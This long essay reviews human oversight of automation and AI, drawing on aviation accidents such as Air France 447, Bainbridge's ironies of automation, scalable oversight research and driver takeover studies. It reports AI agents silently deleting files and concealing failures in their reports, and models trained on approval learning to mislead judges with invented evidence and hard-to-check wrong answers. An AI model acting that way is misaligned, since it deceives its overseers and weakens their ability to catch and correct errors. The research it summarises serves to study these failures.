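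Engineers can then fix what they find. On many aircraft, for example, a pilot cannot engage the reverse thrusters until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, which prevents the deadly mistake of engaging them in flight.

Pooling records makes rare failures visible. Suppose a pain pump delivers a wrong dose once in 10,000. A patient who takes 20 doses a day for a week will probably never see it happen. Staff at a control centre who monitor 300 pumps used at that rate see 6,000 doses a day and can expect about four wrong ones a week, enough to look for a common cause.

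The last part of the argument is that someone has to be accountable for what a machine does, because the machine itself cannot lose a licence or be sued. Shneiderman adds that accountability improves design, because an organisation that must answer for mistakes has reason to keep records, retrain its staff and rebuild the product.

Support for shared control became widespread partly because people can accept it whatever they think about superintelligence. Sceptics can support it because it addresses harms that are already happening, and people who fear extinction can support it as a first step.

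However, people can learn from failures only if they can detect and survive them. Market managers can often repair the damage from a sudden crash if they have good logs of the trades, but nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous virus. AI agents also make failures harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which agents silently edited or deleted files, or reported on their work in ways that concealed failures.

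The other limit is that accountability requires someone to be responsible but does not settle who. It could be the manufacturer or the hospital rather than the person watching the screen. Shneiderman leans this way, arguing that people should see deadly "human mistakes" as design failures.

### Duty and ability

Mitchell and colleagues give the main reply to this programme, which is that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They argue that laws and official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

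The Boeing 737 MAX shows that operators can be responsible for safety without having the knowledge they need to ensure it. Its pilots had formal authority over the plane and were responsible for their passengers' safety, but the user manual did not describe an automatic system called MCAS, and they had no training in how to override it. According to Shneiderman, the designers of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, believed that it could not fail. Two of these aircraft crashed.

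People who oversee AI agents, by contrast, tend to have too much information. An agent produces plans, reasoning, requests to other software and finished work faster than its user can review them. Companies tell users to check the results, but Mitchell and colleagues find that users have almost no tools for checking them effectively. Many users tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely.

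A legal duty could help overseers catch errors, since a company that is liable for poor oversight has a reason to give them time, training and better tools. But the company could also just name an overseer and count on that person to take the blame. The outcome depends on whether regulators test how many errors overseers catch or only check that someone holds the job.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep oversight. Agents can take so many courses of action that no one can test them all in advance, so someone has to judge what they do as they work. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to build in pauses at important moments and interfaces that help a person who has lost track catch up. They also say that organisations that use agents should train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails, and give them enough practice at the underlying work to keep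 their skills.

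## The human-factors objection that automation weakens its human backup

The advice to keep overseers in practice is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave it to engineers who were automating power stations and other industrial plants. She argued that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job and takes away what they need to do them well.

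### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support. The remaining work is usually to watch the automation for faults and take over when one occurs.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output by hand with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overcorrect, so it swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. This operator will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

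The operator also needs to know how the plant generally behaves and what it is doing now. People learn its general behavior by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act on much less information.

Finally, when the operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so the plant needs unusual actions from someone more skilled and less busy than normal.

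The more reliable automation is, the less practice its operators get at handling failures. An operator who works 200 shifts a year would handle an average of two failures a year if the automation failed once in 100 shifts, but only one in 50 years if it failed once in 10,000. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this general problem the "automation conundrum", in which operators know less about what is happening and become less likely to take over successfully as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

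Bainbridge also pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions. The alignment objection starts from a similar worry.

### Watching for rare faults

Bainbridge based her claim about monitoring on laboratory studies of vigilance, particularly Mackworth's work published in 1950. She took them to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

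"Cannot" is probably too strong. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, says the same research showed that visual monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes, so a tired monitor may still catch some faults. Strauch also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring automation. The experiment supports Bainbridge more directly because it compares the two jobs.

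Boredom is only one reason why monitors miss things. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the largest source of errors in pilots' awareness of their situation. Pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them, ahead of lapses in vigilance and overreliance on automation. Shorter shifts would not help a pilot who misses a warning while busy with something else.

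Complacency is another problem. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students sorted letters from numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target. They could hand the sorting to an automatic aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busier, but the share using it did not fall when it failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. Many people in these experiments were slow to respond when the automation got worse, although they did not always trust it too much.

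Some people seem more prone to this than others. In another study that Gawron reviews, 40 students monitored an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring. But they also did worse at the manual tracking, and their scores correlated strongly with everyday lapses of attention (0.71). The questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness, which would make it less useful for choosing people to supervise automation.

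### Falling out of the loop

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris used an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, to automate a navigation task, and then made the system fail. They also measured whether people knew what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next, which is called situation awareness. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

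Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lower awareness was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. If so, regular practice is not a complete remedy, because a skilled operator who has only been watching will still need time to catch up.

The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept, which suggests automating only part of the task and keeping the person involved in the rest. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of these intermediate arrangements. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically examined the degree of automation, and describes their results as somewhat mixed. Partial automation also reduces the person's workload less than fuller automation can.

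### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Less than four hours later, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft whose engines and control surfaces were working normally. All 228 people on board died. Search teams took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the Atlantic. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, then reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

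The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier for a planned rest. Two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up sharply. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the airspeeds. |
| 31 seconds | One airspeed display becomes correct again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
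| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from reaching that angle. When they rejected the airspeed readings, they switched to a mode without this protection. The crew therefore lost the autopilot and the stall protection at almost the same moment, for the same reason.

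An alarm alerted the pilots that the autopilot had disconnected, and they soon identified the loss of airspeed. But neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. BEA could not rule out that they had failed to recognise it, since another alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

The crew's judgement failed almost completely. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, without clearly identifying the problem. It also gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flying pilot may have believed this, because he later reduced thrust and tried to extend the airbrakes. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 indicates an approaching stall, but pilots' theoretical training also associated shaking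 with excessive speed. Guidance bars on the flying pilot's display disappeared and came back, at times directing him to raise the nose.

The copilot who was flying acted in time, but he made the mistake of pulling the nose up. BEA attributed the first sharp pull largely to surprise and could not establish why he kept pulling. The aircraft would have stayed nearly level if he had left the nose alone, so the best immediate response was to do very little. The other copilot saw that they were climbing and told him to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

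The captain had the least current knowledge of anyone in the cockpit. His colleagues told him they had lost control, and there was no time to find out how. The stall warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computers treated measurements of the wing's angle as invalid at very low airspeeds. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

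This accident supports Bainbridge's account of taking over more than her account of monitoring. The crew had been active, having just changed course, probably to avoid bad weather, and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. But they took over at night, in cloud, close to the aircraft's upper limits, and without any training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airline pilots had no chance to learn this in normal work because the autopilot did it, so the crew had probably never developed the skill, rather than lost it through disuse. Bainbridge had reported a similar concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, which later operators would not have.

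### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours' experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and separated the physical skill of flying from the thinking that goes with it.

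The pilots had mostly kept their physical flying skills, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells them which control movements to make, turned off. With both off during arrival, the pilots missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

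The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. All had trained on the older radio equipment but no longer practised with it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned it correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without such an error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position and route is "flat-out intellectual work".

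The researchers also blocked the simulator's airspeed sensors, which gave the pilots a problem like the one on Flight 447. All 16 said that something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the fault. Yet 15 also followed the false airspeed until they set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose when it first sounded, unlike the pilot of Flight 447. Eight pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, but the other eight were slower to bring the aircraft under control and had between 4 and 13.

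About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76).

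Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do the thinking themselves. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. It had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so those whose minds wandered may always have been worse navigators. The pilots also worked without the advice a real copilot would give. However, the results agree with an experiment published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues tested pilots after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

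Fading knowledge may therefore be a bigger problem than fading physical skill, though Bainbridge worried about both. This makes the objection more relevant to AI, because people who supervise software need to understand and diagnose its behaviour but rarely need physical skill.

### What aviation's safety record shows

Flying became much safer over the same decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. This is a good reason to automate, but it does not show that pilots remained good backups. The number of accidents depends on how often a crew faces an emergency and how often it fails to deal with one:

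Accidents = emergencies × share of emergencies the crew mishandles

Suppose crews without automation face 1,000 emergencies in a million flights and mishandle 0.1% of them, which causes one accident. Automation then cuts the emergencies to 100, but crews are out of practice and mishandle 0.5%. The accident rate halves to one in every two million flights, even though crews are five times as likely to mishandle an emergency.

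Other improvements also contributed to aviation's safety record, including the flight recorders that Shneiderman credits. If a new AI system is much less reliable than an autopilot, it would be a mistake to assume that a human supervisor will make it as safe as aviation.

A good safety record can also hide a weak human backup. BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings while cruising and found that crews apparently never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for this fault. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Nobody corrected the problem because these flights did not end in disaster, and BEA lists the failure to learn from them among the factors behind the accident.

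Fixing the machine can be more effective than relying on the person supervising it. After earlier failures, Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the type of airspeed probe used on Flight 447. Air France fitted the new type to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight left Rio.

### Training, crews and protective limits

Bainbridge suggested several ways to reduce the problem. Where stopping a plant is simple and cheap, she recommended shutting it down automatically. Elsewhere, operators could control it by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Some handoffs to drivers may also leave only seconds to respond.

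Training helps most with faults that trainers can foresee. All three pilots of Flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. But they knew the fault was coming during the exercise, which had none of the confusing messages that appeared on the real flight. The copilots had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where an aircraft has more margin before it stalls than at cruising height. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

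Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for handling faults nobody has seen before. She also pointed out that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators learn little from normal work. That investment is hard to justify to a company that automated partly to save labour.

A second person can catch what the first one misses, and on Flight 447 the other copilot did notice the climb. But an A330 pilot cannot easily see how a colleague is moving the control stick, and the two never agreed on a plan. At one point, one took control without saying so and the other immediately took it back. The captain had also implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge. A second supervisor adds much less protection if the same noise, surprise and misleading displays affect both.

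Protective limits are stronger in one respect, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. But on Flight 447 they relied on the same airspeed readings as the autopilot, which was a weakness because a safeguard should not fail for the same reason as the system it protects.

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, covering training, simulators, cockpit displays, and search and rescue. These remedies can make a crew more capable, but the need for them also confirms Bainbridge's point that being at the controls does not by itself make a person a reliable backup.

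### People as a source of safety

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that designers and managers never fully know how people will do a job, and that the system works because people adapt to whatever its designers failed to imagine. They criticize the human factors field for comparing people with machines since the 1950s, finding them too variable, and trying to correct them through training, procedures, design and automation.

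One of Hollnagel and Dekker's examples is a study of operating rooms where teams used new equipment to monitor patients on heart-lung bypass. The standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians assigned and labelled the channels and rearranged the screen. They did this so routinely that staff called the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it when the people who wrote it did not foresee the situation. They add that the Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not learn to adapt to MCAS because they did not know it existed.

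This is a strong reply to a designer who wants to remove people from a system because they make mistakes, but a weaker one to Bainbridge, who also thought that more advanced automation could make the operator's contribution more important. She worried that the job gives operators too little opportunity to develop the abilities that this contribution requires.

Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings landed without following the emergency procedure, which gives Hollnagel and Dekker some support. The pilot of Flight 447 also departed from the procedure, with fatal results. The operating-room technicians were better able to adapt than the flight crews because they could set up the screen before the operation began and had done it many times. Someone who only watches a reliable machine gets little of that practice and may have less than a minute to work out what to do.

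## The alignment argument that supervisors will be unable to judge AI outputs

The objection from AI alignment is that a supervisor may study an output carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is good. Better training, clearer displays and more time would largely address Bainbridge's concerns, but they do less to address this one.

One reason to plan for such a supervisor is that much of the value of advanced AI lies in work people cannot do themselves, such as designing a drug that no chemist would have thought of. As AI systems become able to do more of this work, the supervisor's abilities stay roughly the same. It may be hard to notice when the supervisor can no longer judge the work, because approving a design with a subtle flaw feels the same as approving a sound one. A company that plans to rely on human judgement until it fails may therefore keep relying on it after it has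 failed.

Overestimating supervisors is also worse than underestimating them. Developers who underestimate their supervisors build some tools they did not need, whereas overestimating them lets through errors that nobody is in a position to notice. Because developers also train AI systems on people's judgements, a mistaken judgement can affect a system's later behaviour.

### How the meaning of scalable oversight changed

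Scalable oversight began as a problem of limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody may have dropped. A user could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do this for every training run. Developers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass those by hiding the mess.

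Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true reward on only a small share of its runs and letting it learn which easily available signals predict that reward. The user's considered judgement is still the standard of success, but there isn't enough of it to score every run.

By 2021, "scalable oversight" had a second meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described ways to train a system with only occasional expert feedback, but added that with artificial general intelligence the issue would be safety rather than human effort, because people would eventually be unable to tell whether the system was deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) then defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most skills a task requires.

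They cited the 2016 paper for the idea, although a few more hours of inspection would solve the cleaning robot's problem and might not help with theirs. Many later writers have also cited it for this idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, credits Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both reasons, that human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is hard to evaluate.

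Google DeepMind changed the name from "scalable" to "amplified" oversight partly because "scalable" could also mean overseeing a very large number of cases, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). According to the company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. No real person can do that, so the proposals use AI to help.

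It is hard to know whether such a method works, because people struggle to evaluate the tasks it is meant for. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the case of a system that is trained with one of these methods and then seems to a human overseer to be misbehaving. The overseer has to decide whether to trust their own judgement or a method that was meant to improve on it.

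### Outputs that are too long or too expert to check

Reviewers may be unable to judge an AI's output because it is too long or because it is too difficult, and the two problems need different remedies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield expect length to become a problem before difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

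Reviewers who are short of time miss errors that need no special expertise to find, such as nonexistent references, which any reviewer could catch by looking them up. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up.

More reviewers, or careful checks of a random sample, would help when outputs are long, but much less when nobody available understands the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because they add context the tool lacks. A general-purpose system automates the analysis itself, so a person can properly verify its conclusion only by repeating the work the system was supposed to save.

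### Training on approval favours outputs that look right

The errors discussed so far are accidental and unrelated to the reviewer's weaknesses. But training can favor errors that reviewers are likely to miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, along with right answers. This can happen without the model having any intention to deceive.

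This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain.

Suppose that a reviewer misses 10% of bad outputs. If a system makes errors by accident, 10% of its bad outputs pass. Now suppose that some process generates several bad candidates and looks for one that the reviewer will approve. If the reviewer's mistakes on the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of n candidates passes is:

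P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Bad candidates searched | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

A better reviewer slows the search for a bad output that will pass review but does not stop it. If the reviewer misses only 1% of bad outputs, a search through 10 of them has about a 10% chance of finding one that passes, and a search through 459 has a 99% chance. Reducing the miss rate tenfold makes the search about ten times longer, which may not be much of an obstacle for software.

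Real reviewers can be far worse than this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the ratings. At that rate, again assuming independence, a search would need only six candidates to succeed 99% of the time.

A person who rejected 43 bad outputs in a row would presumably stop trusting the system. But in training, the reward model does most of the rejecting, and the person may see only the output that passed.

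The example is unfair to the reviewer in one way, because a real search also turns up good candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, and the reviewer approves a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then:

Share of approved outputs that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a reviewer approves every correct output and 10% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, 91% of the approved outputs will be correct. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, only 9% of the approved outputs will be. Generating more candidates makes the reviewer more likely to approve something, but it doesn't raise either percentage. Approval is therefore least reliable on tasks that the system usually gets wrong.

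### Average-case and worst-case safety

A miss rate of 10% is an average. If errors arise independently of what the reviewer can see, that average is most of what a designer needs to know. On Flight 447, for example, ice blocked the airspeed probes because of the weather, regardless of how confusing the crew would find the fault.

The deeper disagreement between alignment researchers and people who design teams is over whether to judge a reviewer by average or worst-case performance. Judging the worst case means working out whether any harmful output could get past the reviewer, and whether the system is likely to find it. A test with randomly planted errors can estimate the average miss rate fairly well but provides little information about the worst case. A reviewer who catches 99% of ordinary mistakes is an excellent colleague, but may be a poor defence against a training process that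 keeps whatever the reviewer misses.

The assumption of independence can make a search look more or less effective than it is. Real candidates usually share some flaws, which makes a blind search weaker than the table suggests. If all 44 candidates contain the same flaw, a reviewer who recognises it rejects every one, so the search may do no better than a single attempt. Training, however, makes later outputs resemble the ones that passed, so it can concentrate on flaws the reviewer tends to miss and need fewer attempts.

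Assuming that reviewers err independently also overstates the benefit of adding a second one. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but they may still miss nearly 10% if they have the same blind spots. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

No reviewer of open-ended work could meet a strict worst-case standard, and a system trained only lightly on approval may behave much more like the average case. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how strongly training pushes a system to exploit its judges' weaknesses, which researchers can measure.

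### Evidence that training exploits its judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know which version of the model had produced it.

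| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human verdicts on answers of this kind | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the rise. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges thought of. When it answered questions incorrectly, it gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

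The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the other two, because no human ratings went into that reward. Wen and colleagues chose the two simple tests as a stand-in after watching how people checked programs. The time limits were also short, and some of these errors would not have fooled a reviewer with more time. However, when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

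*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured. The ratings may also be unreliable. In an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text, and the researcher then secretly swapped their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of their first choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't prove that those choices were wrong.

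AI judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

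Zhou deliberately stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. When the model was allowed to reason, approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points. More accurate models limit this gap, because it cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. But this worked because the judge could solve the problems. The method guarantees only that the judge will accept wrong answers no more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, so it is of little use to a supervisor who cannot do the task at all.

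If the alignment argument is right, exploitation should get worse as the gap between system and judge grows. The evidence for this is partial. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one model family, weaker judges tended to be exploited faster during training, but results were mixed when the judge stayed the same and the model being trained was larger.

A supervisor who cannot judge an output might still watch how the system produced it. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists this among the arguments against working on scalable oversight, since anomaly detectors and monitoring could handle many of the same failures. Developers now commonly use one language model to read another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties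 that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### What each approach assumes

| | Human-machine teaming | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who can recognise an error? | A competent person with good information | Possibly nobody without help from AI |
| Are errors accidental? | Mostly, as with faults and bad guesses | Not necessarily, since training may favour errors that pass review |
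| Can people undo actions? | Often, and designers can make it easier | Perhaps not, if a single approved output can do lasting harm |
| How much time is there? | Sometimes only seconds | Often plenty, but more time may not be enough |

The first two rows matter most, especially in combination. The worrying case is a weak supervisor whose approval also decides what the system learns, because training can exploit the gaps in the supervisor's judgment. A strong supervisor leaves few such gaps, and even a weak one catches some accidental errors.

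### Replies from the teaming side

The best-known reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that such a checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a system can safely keep generating candidates until one passes.

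Unit tests and AI judges accept some wrong answers, and generating more candidates cannot fix this. Even with a proof checker, a person has to confirm that the statement proved is the one they cared about. Advice on economic policy could be about as hard to check as to produce, because the results may take years to appear and have many causes. The reply is therefore right about a large and valuable class of tasks, but the alignment argument is mainly about tasks outside that class.

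People can also make up for some missing knowledge by questioning the system. Bowman and colleagues tested this with "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, have ordinary people supervise it, and use the experts' answers only to mark the results. Four people who could chat with an unreliable assistant averaged 75% on specialised exam questions, compared with 57% for people alone and 66% for the model at its best. On reading questions with a five-minute limit, the figures were 77%, 49% and 67% respectively.

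These people found ways to test the assistant. They asked for quotations they could look up in the passage, and restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. But they saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could do. They were also overconfident. When the group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, only 81% of its answers to the exam questions were right.

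Jain and colleagues argue that overseeing advanced AI is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction. They found that people were still more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the cases where its confidence was lowest. If they are right, the skills of people who design human-machine teams are part of the solution even if the alignment argument is correct.

Selection for approval also affects only the judgements that developers select on. Developers could keep a separate panel of slow, careful reviewers whose verdicts never enter training. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had answers and tests from people who worked without a time limit. But such a panel catches only what its members can recognise, and developers who keep revising a system until the panel is satisfied are selecting for its approval too.

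Bodkin and colleagues propose a check for outputs that are too long to read. Independent auditors would pick out pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. This would preserve some human understanding while adding only a modest burden. The proposal does not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field knows.

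Finally, designers can limit the damage that a mistaken approval does. Horvitz's undo button works whether an error is accidental or results from training, provided someone discovers the error in time. A company can withdraw a faulty software update within minutes of the first complaint, but it can do much less about a subtle flaw that nobody notices until other systems depend on it.

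## Can drivers take back control in time?

Driving is a good test of whether a supervisor can act in time, because the driver has only seconds to respond and cannot undo a collision. Most experiments have measured how quickly people respond to a takeover request, which level 3 systems issue. But the hands-free systems sold by Ford and General Motors are level 2 and may give the driver no such request.

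### From request to intervention

In a takeover, the driver perceives a signal or a hazard, understands the situation, decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The takeover time covers these steps, up to the driver's first intervention. The time budget starts at the same moment but ends when the automation reaches its limit, for example when the car would hit an obstacle or run out of lane markings to follow.

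The time budget has to be longer than the takeover time, because the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. A car at 72 mph covers about 97 metres in 3 seconds. Even a good car braking as hard as it can on a dry road then needs roughly another 59 metres to stop. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond to a stationary obstacle therefore needs almost 5 seconds' warning.

### What 129 studies measured

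In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from drivers whose car gave them a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

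The researchers analysed these results in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages, and built a statistical model that combined both approaches and held other variables constant. The comparisons within experiments gave these differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
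|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Request with sound or vibration instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The last row rests on very few experiments. The size of the effect of handheld devices is also uncertain, since the statistical model estimated it at about 0.6 seconds, but all three methods found that such devices slow drivers down. One reason is that a driver has to put the phone down and move their arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

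The effect of the time budget has more to do with motivation than ability. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their posture before taking control, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Several experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard, which can be dangerous. Takeover time does not capture this because it is measured only up to the driver's first input.

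Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and people took over about a second faster the second time. A driver on a real motorway may have gone months without a takeover when one is needed, so the laboratory averages are probably too optimistic for that driver.

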